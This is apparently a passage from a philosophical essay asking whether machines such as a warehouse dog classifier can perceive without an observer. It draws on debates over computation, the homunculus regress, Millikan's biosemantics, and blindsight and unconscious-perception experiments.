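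Someone also has to choose a partition by deciding where the system ends, which differences between its states count, and which changes to make when testing it. Unlike a choice of labels, this choice can lead to false predictions. If an engineer draws the line between low and high at 1 volt but the gate switches at 2.5, she will wrongly predict that 2 volts on both inputs gives a high output.

Once those matters are settled, the grain, or how finely to describe the states, is still open. Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can determine it. They mention effective information, a measure the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses to compare descriptions by how much information a system's present state gives about its next. For a deterministic gate, effective information is the information in the output, in bits, when each combination of inputs is set equally often.

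The gate with three levels shows how this would work. Of its nine combinations of inputs, one gives low, one gives high and seven give middle, so the effective information is

(1/9) log₂ 9 + (1/9) log₂ 9 + (7/9) log₂ (9/7) ≈ 0.99 bits

Described as an "and" or an "or", the gate has four input combinations, of which three give one result and one gives the other, so the figure is 0.81 bits. The finer description therefore scores higher on this measure, but it also has more input combinations to distinguish. Dividing each figure by the information in the inputs, which is 3.17 bits for the finer description and 2 bits for the coarser, gives 0.31 and 0.41, so the coarser description then scores higher.

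Ma and Kanai accept that different measures can select different grains, and that the choice of measure depends on one's theory of consciousness. They claim only that the system determines the grain for a given partition, set of interventions and measure. This is enough to distinguish grain from labels, but the theorist still has to choose all three.

### Lookup tables and metal strips

Ma and Kanai propose two criteria that a computational property must meet to matter to consciousness. The first is that the property must not depend on how anyone labels the system's variables. For example, swapping the x and y axes doesn't change a triangle's angles, but which side of a coin counts as "heads" is only a convention.

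The second criterion, on causal organisation, requires that the system's variables constrain one another and that this shows when someone changes one of them. Their example is a Hopfield network, whose units push one another towards one of several stored patterns. The three lamps behave much like a very small Hopfield network. If all are on and someone switches one off, the other two turn it back on. If she switches off two, the third goes off as well.

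A lookup table listing the final pattern for each starting pattern could give the same answers as the lamps. But it has no process in which one lamp corrects another, so changing an item partway through would not set off a correction. Ma and Kanai conclude that the table fails the second criterion. A recording of the lamps fails it too, since changing one frame has no effect on the next.

Ma and Kanai also discuss a bimetallic strip, which bends when warmed because its two bonded metals expand by different amounts. It bends regardless of what anyone calls it, and it responds reliably if someone changes its temperature. It still fails the second criterion because, at this level of description, it has only one variable and nothing to constrain it. Many thermostats contain such a strip. If the system includes the strip, the furnace and the room, its parts constrain one another, because the room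 bends the strip, the strip switches the furnace, and the furnace warms the room. Whether a heating system passes therefore depends on the partition, which Ma and Kanai leave to theory and experiment.

The second criterion is also a poor test of whether something computes. A chip that looks up products in a stored multiplication table computes in the ordinary sense. The dog classifier may itself fail the criterion, since its later layers do not affect its earlier ones and it treats each frame separately. Ma and Kanai make a related criticism of standard chatbots, whose internal activity does not continue between sessions. If Ma and Kanai are right, such systems lack something that consciousness requires, but they could still compute.

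### Instructions that never run

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) concedes to Chalmers that a rock matches only one run of a program, but argues that one run is enough for his purpose. He starts with a machine of Turing's, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If the brake stays off, the wheel can only go 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter that goes from 1 to 6 matches it if 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third. Bishop says we can match a robot's whole run to a counter or a rock in the same way, once we know all the inputs the robot will receive.

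Suppose a robot looking at a red square experiences red purely because of the program it runs. Bishop imagines deleting, one at a time, the instructions for what it would do if it saw something else. None of them runs while the square is there. Once they are all gone, the robot goes through a fixed series of steps. If its experience stopped along the way, removing an instruction that the robot was not using would have stopped it. Bishop finds that as implausible as Chalmers finds fading experience in the argument about replacing neurons. So the final robot would still experience red, and so would every rock that goes through a matching series. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough for experience.

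Ron Chrisley objected that the deletions change what happens in the robot. Before taking a branch, a program tests a condition, such as whether the sensor reads zero, and deleting the other branch also removes the test. Bishop answers that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, routinely remove tests whose results they can work out in advance. It would be strange if a robot's experience depended on which compiler an engineer used. This is less strange if experience depends on how a program gets its results, because compilers are designed to preserve the results but not every step that produces them.

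The move from the final robot to the rock is harder to defend. Deleting unused instructions leaves the robot's memory cells and circuits in place, and they still affect one another. A counter goes reliably from one number to the next, but it has no parts that correspond to those cells. Bishop thinks this does not matter, because the same program can run on any hardware. But he and Chalmers disagree about whether the counter is running the program at all, even for one run.

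Bishop's argument is also about experience, not perception. He describes two robots that run the same program in front of a red card. One has a working colour sensor, and the other has a broken sensor that always reports red. He argues that if the first robot experiences red, so does the second. In the earlier article, he compares a robot with a similar fault to a person hallucinating red. But someone who hallucinates a red card does not see one, even if a real red card is in front of her. The robot with the broken sensor would report red whatever colour the card was, which is a good reason to say that it does not perceive the card's colour. What a machine would have done in other circumstances can therefore matter to whether it perceives, even if it makes no difference to experience.

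### Choosing what to change

According to Ma and Kanai, Lerchner's claim that computation needs a mapmaker applies to mechanisms too. They report him as saying that anyone who calls a physical state a "readout" has already labelled it. They then consider a similar objection to their own view, that whoever decides which interventions count has chosen an alphabet of permitted changes, so there is still a mapmaker.

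Someone does have to choose. An engineer may test the gate by changing its input voltages and never its temperature, and she would get different results if the gate were overheating. But after she has chosen, an experiment can still prove her wrong, as it did when she drew the line at 1 volt, whereas no experiment can prove her wrong for calling 5 volts "dog". Ma and Kanai are right that this difference is real, and the reply they consider ignores it.

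The choice of boundary and grain is a bigger problem for theories of experience than for theories of computation. Two engineers can describe the same chip differently and both be right, but it is hard to believe that whether the chip feels anything depends on which description they use. Chalmers accepts that a single piece of matter could have two minds if it implemented two suitable automata. On this view, whether the chip feels anything doesn't depend on the engineers' descriptions, though many people will find the view hard to accept.

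Bishop and Nasuto agree that voltages affect one another however anyone describes them, but object that someone has to say which mechanisms belong to the same type. They think evolution does not help, because natural selection favours mechanisms that are useful to an organism and does not settle which of several computational descriptions is correct.

But a stone weighs 5 kg whether or not anyone classifies it that way, even though what it has in common with other 5 kg stones may be abstract. The gate that computes "and" or "or" shows that more than one description fits, but not that none fits without an observer. Bishop and Nasuto also argue that two systems could have the same causal organisation although only one has anything at stake. If so, the right organisation may not be enough for consciousness, but both systems would still compute.

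### Names and groups of photographs

Suppose the warehouse classifier correctly sorts six photographs, two each of dogs, cats and foxes, into three groups. A programmer can assign the names "dog", "cat" and "fox" to those groups in six ways. The six photographs can be divided into three groups in 90 ways, and renaming the groups doesn't change one division into another. The two dog photographs stay together whatever the names are, because the last step of the program selects the first score whenever it is the largest, whether it is 4 or 3.7.

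Someone could use Putnam's method to regroup the photographs, for example by counting the exact voltages from the first dog and those from the first cat as a single symbol. This grouping would fit the six photographs, but she could not use it to classify a seventh or to predict when the gate will lock. Dividing the photographs into dogs, cats and foxes lets her do both.

*Does a Computer Think if No One Is Around to See It?* makes the bolder claim that a single run of a program contains many other equally valid computations. Its example is a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes it into the results for all the others. But the decoding may perform most of the computation. If turning the classifier's answer for one photograph into its answer for another takes a program as complex as the classifier, it is more natural to say that the decoding program computed the second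 answer.

People created the classifier's grouping by choosing the categories and labelling the training pictures, but the classifier goes on sorting pictures while the guard is asleep, just as water flows through a canal that people dug even when nobody is there. People choose the names and which of several correct descriptions to use, but those choices don't determine whether a description is correct. Searle could reply that all this is only physics and keep the word "computation" for symbols that someone interprets. Ma and Kanai allow for readers who use the word that way. The choice of word makes little difference, because functionalists can base their view on the causal structure whatever anyone calls it.

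What the groups mean is a separate question. Sprevak's two machines perform the same computation on Dewhurst's account, yet one is about chess and the other about share prices, so something besides the computation must determine what each machine is about. For the classifier, this could be the people who use it or the dogs in front of its camera. Shagrir also separates computation from meaning. He thinks that whether something is a computer is partly a matter of perspective, but he denies that this makes what the brain represents a matter of perspective too.

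Experience is also a separate matter. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the task. The harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties that a computational description picks out, a claim he calls plausible but not obvious.

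## If outputs need an observer, who observes the outputs of the brain?

When the guard looks out of the window at the dog, signals travel from her retinas to the visual cortex at the back of her brain. Some cells there respond to edges at a particular angle in a particular part of the scene. This activity is a physical state, like the voltages in the warehouse computer. If voltages need a reader to mean "dog" simply because they are physical, then the activity in her cortex needs a reader too. Nobody outside her is looking at it, so the reader must be inside her. But recognising the activity as a sign of a dog is itself a kind of perceiving. A second reader would have to interpret whatever happens inside the first, a third would have to interpret the second, and so on, and the guard would never see the dog.

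Philosophers call this the homunculus regress, from the Latin for "little man". Aristotle's puzzle was about how we perceive that we see, but this regress arises even if the guard never notices that she is seeing.

People see dogs, so some physical states must be about things even though nobody reads them. Defenders of the argument against machine perception already accept this about the guard's brain in the fourth step, so they can't say that the classifier's states need a reader merely because they are physical. They have to find something that brain states have and the classifier's states lack.

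### The viewer in the head

Descartes warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain looking at the images from the first. But he also suggested that the soul could look at those images, as Balderas Rosas (2014) notes in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*. This replaces the inner eyes with a soul, and how the soul sees is just as hard to explain.

Gilbert Ryle used regress arguments against several such pictures in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). One was that people act intelligently by first consulting rules in their heads. Ryle objected that people can consult rules intelligently or stupidly, so a chess player would need further rules for consulting the first ones. Another was that we see a dog by observing inner patches of colour. Ryle agreed that seeing a dog involves having visual sensations, but denied that having a sensation is a way of observing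 that sensation. If it were, observing the sensation would require another sensation, and so on.

These arguments worried Jerry Fodor, who believed that the brain computes in an inner language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor admitted in 1975 that the arguments seem to apply to every area of cognitive psychology. He said he would be "in trouble" if it was a mistake to give mechanical answers to questions that Ryle considered conceptual.

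In 1971, Anthony Kenny introduced the name "homunculus fallacy" for carelessly applying words for human beings to things that are not enough like them. To him, the little man in the head was only the crudest case. He was following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or to be blind. By that standard, neither a brain nor the dog classifier sees, but a robot might see if it behaved enough like a person.

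Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, argues against what he calls the Cartesian theatre, a supposed place in the brain where unconscious processes send their results for an audience to appreciate. He compares consciousness to fame. A novelist's fame consists in things like being talked about and invited onto television, rather than causing them. Likewise, information about the dog becomes conscious when it prevails over competing information and influences what the guard remembers, says and does, without having to reach a special place in the brain. Dennett saw that this comparison could bring the regress back, since people are famous in the minds of other people. He therefore prefers a comparison with political influence, because one process can influence another without knowing about it.

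### Dividing the viewer into simpler parts

Dennett proposed a general way out of the regress in 1978. In Dennett (2008), *Competition in the brain*, he quotes it and says it is still basically right. A psychologist may start by imagining little men in the head, as long as each does only part of the person's job and needs less intelligence to do it. Each little man's job is then divided among simpler ones. Eventually a little man only has to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

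Suppose the job is to find the dog's outline in a picture. One group of clerks looks for short edges, and another joins the edges into an outline. To find an edge, a clerk calculates the difference in brightness between two neighbouring points and writes "edge" if it is above 50. If the points have values of 200 and 40, the difference is 160, so she writes "edge". She doesn't need to know what a dog is, or even that the numbers stand for brightness, so a simple circuit can replace her. Since no clerk has to see the dog, the explanation doesn't assume any seeing that would itself need to be explained.

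Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, compares the usual complaint about homunculi to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works because of its "dormative virtue". An inner viewer with all the guard's abilities would likewise fail to explain how she sees. Clerks who can only subtract would explain more, provided that her seeing can really be divided into tasks that simple. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, gives the example of a 1974 model that divides working memory into a store for speech, a store for visual information and a "central executive", which coordinates the stores and separates relevant information from irrelevant. The executive is still a fairly clever homunculus, so the explanation is incomplete until someone divides up the executive as well.

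Nizami argues in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that Dennett never gets rid of the little man in the brain. When neuroscientists use a series of nerve impulses to infer what an animal is seeing, he says, they stand in for a being inside the brain who would have to make the same inference. That being would need a brain of its own, with another being in it. This is a fair criticism of a scientist who explains seeing by saying that the impulses inform the brain about a dog. It is less effective against Dennett, because the impulses can make the next cell fire, or fail to, without the cell inferring anything.

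Dennett once pictured neurons as obedient workers, but by 2008 he thought they compete for energy, raw materials and influence. A computer, by contrast, powers all its circuits whatever they do. He suggests this is why many people feel a computer could never care about anything, though he sees no reason why silicon couldn't care. If he is right, brains differ from present chips in a way that may affect whether they can care, but neither needs an observer to read its outputs.

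### Searle's charge against computational psychology

Searle thinks Dennett's method fails at the last step. His example is a computer that multiplies six by eight. We can imagine a homunculus who knows how to multiply. Below him are others who only know how to add six to itself seven times, then some who convert numbers into binary, and at the bottom some who only write 0s and 1s. Searle objects that nothing in the physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so the bottom level still needs an interpreter outside the whole series.

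He makes the same charge when he asks who reads the description in Marr's theory of vision. He thinks psychologists who say the brain computes assume, without saying so, a little man who uses it. He compares the visual system to a nail being hammered into a board. A physicist could calculate how far the nail will go from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but nobody supposes that the nail does the calculation. In his view, the visual system doesn't compute the distance of an object either.

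Searle does not face the regress himself. He says that seeing ends in an experience rather than a set of symbols, and an experience does not need a reader.

But Dennett's solution does not depend on calling anything a 0 or a 1. If the clerk is replaced by a nerve cell that fires when one point is brighter than its neighbour, the effect of that firing on other cells is what matters. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, argues that even symbols can do without an observer. Living cells process DNA in groups of three chemical units, and most of the 64 possible groups stand for a particular amino acid. Nothing about a group by itself determines which amino acid it stands for, but the cell's machinery follows the code whether or not a biologist is watching.

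Searle could reply, as he does about computers, that this is only chemistry and that "code" is our word for it. But if chemistry can explain how a cell builds a protein without a reader, voltages can explain how a machine shuts a gate without one. So the lack of a reader is no reason to think the machine perceives nothing.

### Whether only whole animals see

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think the question of who reads the brain's outputs rests on a confusion, which they named the mereological fallacy in 2003. Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes, and the fallacy is to say of a part something that makes sense only of the whole, such as that an aeroplane's engines fly. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they say that seeing belongs to the animal, because it is the animal that moves closer for a better view, looks under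 the hedge and jumps out of a predator's way. If nothing in the brain sees, there is no inner viewer whose seeing needs explaining.

Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that it is useful to stretch those words to cover them. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and in the same way part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child can point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, but no part of a brain can point at anything.

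Bennett and Hacker also discuss patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' strange behaviour by saying that one half does not know what the other half sees. Bennett and Hacker think this adds nothing to what scientists already know about the cut and the functions of the two halves. They may be right about the words "know" and "see". But to predict which hand will pick out the object in a picture, a scientist has to know which half received information about the picture, and Bennett and Hacker deny that a brain contains information in any ordinary sense. *The Concept of Mind* has the same weakness in places, where it rules out certain words without explaining how anything works.

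Searle replied that a brain is part of a person's body and not part of a person, so there is no fallacy about parts and wholes. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises the same doubt. Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is at least part of a human being. Searle also held that consciousness occurs in the brain much as digestion occurs in the stomach. Bennett and Hacker reply that if someone asks the guard where she saw the dog, the answer is "from the window", never "in my visual cortex". That is true of the everyday question, but a surgeon who asks it may mean something different.

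Bennett and Hacker think it is a mistake to say that a computer calculates, but not a mistake about parts and wholes. They argue that a computer, like a slide rule, gives results without calculating, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts. Their account of seeing, however, depends mostly on what an animal does. A network in a robot would be no more of a perceiver than a visual cortex is, but the robot might drive round some crates to get a better view of a dog. They could reply that the robot's behaviour is still not enough like an animal's, but they would then have to say how much more like an animal's it must be.

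### A robot that nobody reads

Suppose the company that owns the warehouse goes bankrupt. The guard leaves and nobody looks at the logs again, but a patrol robot with a solar-powered charger keeps running for years. Whenever "dog" gets the highest score, the robot drives to the gate and shuts the dog out. Sometimes it mistakes a blowing sack for a dog and drives there needlessly. Dilworth, who counted a gallery alarm as a perceiver, would readily count this robot as one too.

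Lerchner would not count the robot as a mapmaker. His mapmaker is the whole organism, and he says its metabolism divides a continuous world into distinct states without the organism choosing where the divisions go. In the robot, engineers chose which voltages to treat as the same, and their choices remain in the chip after they have gone. But it is unclear why this difference should matter. If an organism can sort the world without anyone reading the result, the robot's circuits might too, regardless of who set the thresholds.

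Lerchner argues that because what the symbols mean has no effect on the machine, the robot could have experience only if the chip's material alone made it capable of experience, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because loading a different program changes the charges in the chip, and so changes how its parts affect one another. Similarly, a brain is made of the same material in dreamless sleep as when awake, but its activity is different. Lerchner could still insist that the robot has the wrong kind of physical activity for experience, but then he would be excluding it for lacking experience rather than for lacking a reader.

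If users make a machine's states into symbols, as Searle holds, then the robot stopped processing symbols when the last user left, although nothing inside it changed. Searle can accept this and say that the robot was only ever a circuit that turns wheels. A program alone isn't enough to meet his standard, because the robot's hardware must give its states intrinsic meaning, as a brain does. But "intrinsic" only means that brain states don't need a reader to have meaning, and doesn't explain how that is possible.

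The philosopher Ruth Millikan tries to explain this in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and the article "Biosemantics" (1989). In her theory, what an output means depends on the systems that use it rather than on a reader. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving interrupts feeding, and it has helped beavers survive only when there was danger. For Millikan, that is why the splash means danger, even when a nervous beaver slaps the water for no reason. In general, she says, a state represents the condition that had to hold for the systems using it to succeed in the way that led evolution or learning to preserve them.

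The same account applies inside a single animal. A signal from a frog's eye makes the frog's tongue shoot out, which has helped frogs survive only when it brought in food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is food in a certain place, not just that something small and dark is moving. The muscles that move the tongue use the signal without reading it. Balderas Rosas quotes an early remark by Dennett that a representation always needs a user outside it. Millikan can agree, because on her theory the user does not have to understand anything.

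The robot comes close to meeting Millikan's conditions. Its steering uses the dog score, and a trip to the gate keeps a dog out only if there is a dog. A guide dog serves people's purposes and still sees the kerb. This weakens the objection that the robot's steering has its function only because engineers wanted to keep dogs out, although Millikan does allow designers' purposes to give artefacts functions. The objection is weaker still if the robot has gone on learning since the guard left and has kept the responses that worked.

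Meeting Millikan's conditions for representation is not enough for seeing, though. The beaver's splash represents danger but doesn't see anything. Even the lock in the original warehouse uses the dog score in her sense, since the lock works as intended only if there is a dog. Her theory can explain how the score is about dogs and how it can be wrong, but a state needs something more to be a perception.

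The argument that only the guard observes the dog is still right about the word on the screen, and perhaps about any machine that only prints words, because only people use what it prints. But it does not show that the abandoned robot fails to see. To show that, its defenders need to identify something besides a reader that animals have and the robot lacks. The robot already acts on what its camera picks up, so they can't appeal to action alone. They could say that the robot is not alive, but the usual reason for thinking that life matters is that experience may depend on it. Their case against the robot then depends on whether something can see without experiencing anything.

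## Can there be perception without experience?

If people can perceive things that they do not experience, a robot's lack of experience does not prove that it fails to see the dog. Psychologists have looked for such cases in patients with brain damage, in healthy people who only glimpse a picture, and in people who are busy with something else. Most of the experiments compare what people can do with what they say they saw. The results are hard to interpret because someone who says she saw nothing may have seen a little.

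### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people blind in part of their field of view. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that such patients could point to a light they said they couldn't see, if they were willing to guess. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight.

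Weiskrantz's first patient, DB, reported seeing nothing to his left. But when he had to choose, he could tell an X from an O there, and distinguish lines at different angles. Trevethan (2006) found that DB could even detect fainter patterns on his blind side than on his sighted side, at 8 per cent contrast compared with 12 per cent. Another patient, GY, lost most of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts, yet in some experiments he judged the direction of moving things on his blind side almost perfectly. A third patient, TN, had damage on both sides of the brain, but walked down a corridor unaided and avoided the obstacles in it.

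In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), Nicholas Humphrey recalls working with Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. She seemed completely blind until Humphrey offered her treats for trying to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run round obstacles and pick up peanuts. But as *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* (2026) points out, a monkey cannot deny seeing what it responds to, so it is harder to show that Helen experienced nothing. An engineer can easily make a robot print "I see nothing", but nobody would treat that as evidence of what the robot experiences.

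### What "I didn't see it" can mean

In a hypothetical eye test, a faint dot appears on some trials but not others. A woman says "seen" on 31 per cent of the trials with a dot and 7 per cent of those without. She may miss so many dots because her eyesight is poor or because she is cautious about saying "seen", and signal detection theory offers a way to separate these explanations.

According to the theory, her visual system produces some amount of evidence for a dot on every trial. The amount varies at random, so it is sometimes quite high when there is no dot. Over many trials it forms a bell curve, and showing a dot moves the whole curve up without changing its width. She says "seen" whenever the evidence is above a certain level, her criterion. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. Her bias, c, is how far her criterion lies above the point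 halfway between them. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of dot trials on which she says "seen", F is the share of blank trials on which she does, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Here z(0.31) is about −0.50 and z(0.07) is about −1.48, so d′ is about 0.98 and c is about 0.99. If she favoured neither answer, c would be 0.

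Her criterion is so high that the evidence from an average dot falls below it. If she had the same eyesight but were not cautious, she would say "seen" on about 69 per cent of the dot trials and 31 per cent of the blank ones. If she had to say which of two intervals contained a dot, she would be right about 76 per cent of the time, because she could pick the one with more evidence. An experimenter might conclude that she detects dots without experiencing them, when in fact she saw many of them dimly and was reluctant to say so.

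But the theory does not show that she did experience them. One could calculate d′ and c for a smoke alarm by counting how often it goes off with and without a fire. Sensitivity measures how well responses distinguish the presence of a stimulus from its absence. Evidence below the criterion may or may not involve any experience.

### Whether GY is only being cautious

The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that blindsight is weak and unusual conscious vision, which patients are reluctant to report. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), he draws on experiments by Azzopardi and Cowey, who measured the reluctance of a patient, GY, to report a target (c). GY's c was about 2 when he had to say whether anything had appeared, and about 0 when he had to choose which of two intervals contained the target. Someone with a c of 2 and a sensitivity (d′) of 2 would report only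 16 per cent of targets but could choose the right interval 92 per cent of the time.

GY's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Stoerig and Barth told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it for lights on his blind side, but he pressed it for lights across much of that side when told to do so if he was aware of something. Other patients report some experience too. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, concluded that a patient, GR, had poor conscious vision rather than unconscious vision. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) describes eight patients who all reported sensing something on their blind side at least occasionally, four of them on more than a tenth of trials.

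In reply, Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* cites an experiment in which GY was shown weaker stimuli on his sighted side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the sighted side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers for both sides, so a general reluctance to commit himself doesn't explain the difference. But his bets matched his accuracy less closely on the blind side.

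Phillips answers that GY's experiences on the two sides may differ in kind. He draws a comparison with an experiment by Lau and Passingham, in which a second figure appeared soon after a square or a diamond. People identified the shape equally well whether the delay was 33 or 104 milliseconds, but they reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Other researchers found that at 33 milliseconds the two figures blend into one. People can work out the shape from the blend but be unwilling to say they saw it. GY might likewise have experiences that he does not count as seeing.

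This explains why GY would deny seeing something, but Michel and Lau object that a vague awareness of something happening would not let him tell which of two stimuli he was looking at. They also point to SL, the patient whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*. She did no better than chance on four of five tasks, yet reported awareness more than half the time, so whatever she was aware of did not help her do those tasks.

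In another experiment, GY had to say where a pattern had *not* appeared. When high-contrast patterns appeared on his blind side, he wrongly chose their actual location 62 per cent of the time. This looks like unconscious perception, since someone who saw the pattern would choose the other place. Phillips suggests that GY followed his usual hunch unless he clearly saw the pattern. That would be an odd strategy, because someone who can follow a hunch can also do the opposite. But Phillips is right that the result is also puzzling if GY perceived the pattern unconsciously. If unconscious information can guide a slow, deliberate choice, it is unclear why he couldn't use it to choose the other place.

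Caution explains GY's results best when the stimuli moved, because his d′ was then the same in both kinds of test. With still patterns, his d′ was higher when he chose between intervals, a difference that a steady criterion would not produce. Phillips suggests that GY's criterion drifted from trial to trial, which made his d′ in the other test look lower than it was. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion would drift only for still patterns. One possibility is that GY had no experience of the still patterns to keep his criterion steady.

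Michel and Lau also doubt that every signal below a person's criterion is a faint experience. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't have faint experiences of elephants whenever this happens. This shows that some activity in the visual system involves no experience. The example is weaker evidence about GY, because his signals, unlike random firing, guide correct answers.

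### Whether the person perceives anything

Phillips argues that any supposed case of unconscious perception faces a dilemma. If the evidence that people are unaware of a stimulus comes from what they say, they may be aware of it but cautious about saying so. If a stricter test shows that they cannot detect the stimulus at all, any effect it still has may belong to a part of the visual system rather than to the person. For the sake of argument, he accepts Burge's view that perception requires constancies and must belong to the individual. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips and Block disagree about whether any experiment has shown a case that meets these conditions without experience.

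Blindsight may not involve constancies. DB matched colours by the wavelength of the light reaching him, without allowing for the illumination, and GY seems to detect sharp edges and sudden changes rather than objects.

Masking gives better evidence of constancy. A mask is a picture that appears straight after another and stops people from noticing it. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, put the threshold for noticing the first picture at a gap of about 50 milliseconds. The brain can still process a masked word's meaning and begin to prepare a response, according to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*. In an experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge, people named the colour of a mask that followed a coloured patch. The lighting changed just before the mask appeared, so the patch could match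 the mask in surface colour or in the light it sent to the eye, but not in both. People answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched, even if they could not detect the patch. Their visual systems had therefore allowed for the change in lighting.

Phillips accepts that this is good evidence of unconscious representation. But he thinks the first patch only made the visual system quicker to process the second, so that the person could not use the first colour to decide anything.

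Ned Block prefers experiments in which one eye is shown a bright pattern that changes ten times a second and the other an ordinary picture. People often report only the pattern, for many seconds at a time. In one study, by Jiang and colleagues, the hidden picture had a nude on one side and scrambled fragments of nudes on the other. The researchers excluded anyone who noticed a difference. Participants then judged the tilt of a striped patch, which people do more accurately where they are paying attention. Their accuracy showed that the nudes had attracted or repelled their attention roughly in line with their sexual preferences. Block argues that these preferences belong to the person, so the perception of the nude does too.

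Phillips replies that people's pupils also respond in line with their sexual preferences, but that this does not make the response something the person does. Block cites research showing that attention and imagery affect the pupils too, so their response is not a simple reflex. This doesn't help him much, because even an involuntary response can depend on complicated thought, as when someone blushes at a remark.

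Block also cited a study in which odd scenes, such as a basketball game played with a watermelon, became visible through the changing pattern sooner than ordinary ones. Phillips objected that odd scenes may simply be easier to notice once they start to emerge. Block accepted that experiments of this type had poor controls, but thought this one probably avoided the problem.

Even if people sometimes perceive things unconsciously, Phillips's standard makes this hard to show in an experiment. He wants evidence that the person can use the information, but he also regards a deliberate judgement about a stimulus as good evidence that the person consciously perceived it.

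### Betting on a blank

To avoid the criterion problem, Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, had nine people compare two of their own judgements. Each trial had one interval with a striped patch, tilted left or right, with masks before and after it, and another with the masks but no patch. People said which way the patch tilted in each interval and bet on the answer they were more confident about. If they could judge the real patches without any awareness, those answers would feel like guesses, like their answers about the blank intervals. They would get the tilt right more than half the time but bet on the real patch only half the time.

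Instead, as soon as people did better than chance at judging the tilt, they also bet on the real patch more often than not. When they were right about 75 per cent of the tilts, they bet on the real patch about 69 per cent of the time. A simulated observer that made the best possible use of its evidence showed a similar gap, because it judged the tilt from one interval but had to compare noisy evidence from two to place its bet. The gap is therefore not a sign that people lacked awareness.

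The experiment doesn't rule out a small amount of unconscious perception. The ideal simulation explained 56.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and one with slightly worse bets explained 56.3 per cent. People might also bet well on a hunch that involves no visual experience. Peters and Lau got similar results when they asked which interval looked more visible, but someone could answer that from a hunch too. They say their results do not exclude effects like the faster responses in the masking experiments. In their informal survey, 94 per cent of respondents believed in subliminal perception, but 64 per cent did not think anyone had demonstrated it convincingly.

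### The line that people missed

About half of people counting basketball passes in a film fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and they usually test for it by asking whether people noticed anything unusual. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, including Phillips, also asked about the thing that people denied noticing, in five experiments with about 25,000 participants.

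In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6 per cent of them then correctly chose which side the line had appeared on. In a larger version, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

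In three of the experiments, some people were shown no extra object but answered the same questions, so c could be calculated. In the last of these, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. About 71 per cent of those shown the shape said they noticed something, as did 7 per cent of those not shown it. This gives a c of 0.45, which means people leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing. Those who denied noticing the shape still did better than chance at reporting its colour and form, but not at reporting which side it had been on.

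These results show that people who deny noticing something can still have information about it as a group, but not that each person has a little. If 27 per cent of the 107 people knew where the line was and the rest guessed, about 64 per cent would be right. The information was also slight in the last experiment, where the d′ of 0.23 for the object's form corresponds to about 55 per cent correct for someone with no bias. Nartker and colleagues think the people who denied noticing probably had some faint experience, but call this tentative because unconscious perception could produce the same answers.

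### Experiments from 2026

Newer work gives further reasons to treat reports of seeing and not seeing with care. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026), 505 people tried to reproduce faint striped patches, though on some trials no patch appeared. Changing how often a patch appeared, or the rewards for different answers, affected whether people reproduced anything. Directing their attention affected how much contrast they gave the patch. This supports Phillips's point that reports can change while experience stays the same, though the study relied on a statistical model to separate the two. Having to say on other trials whether a patch was present also biased people's reproductions.

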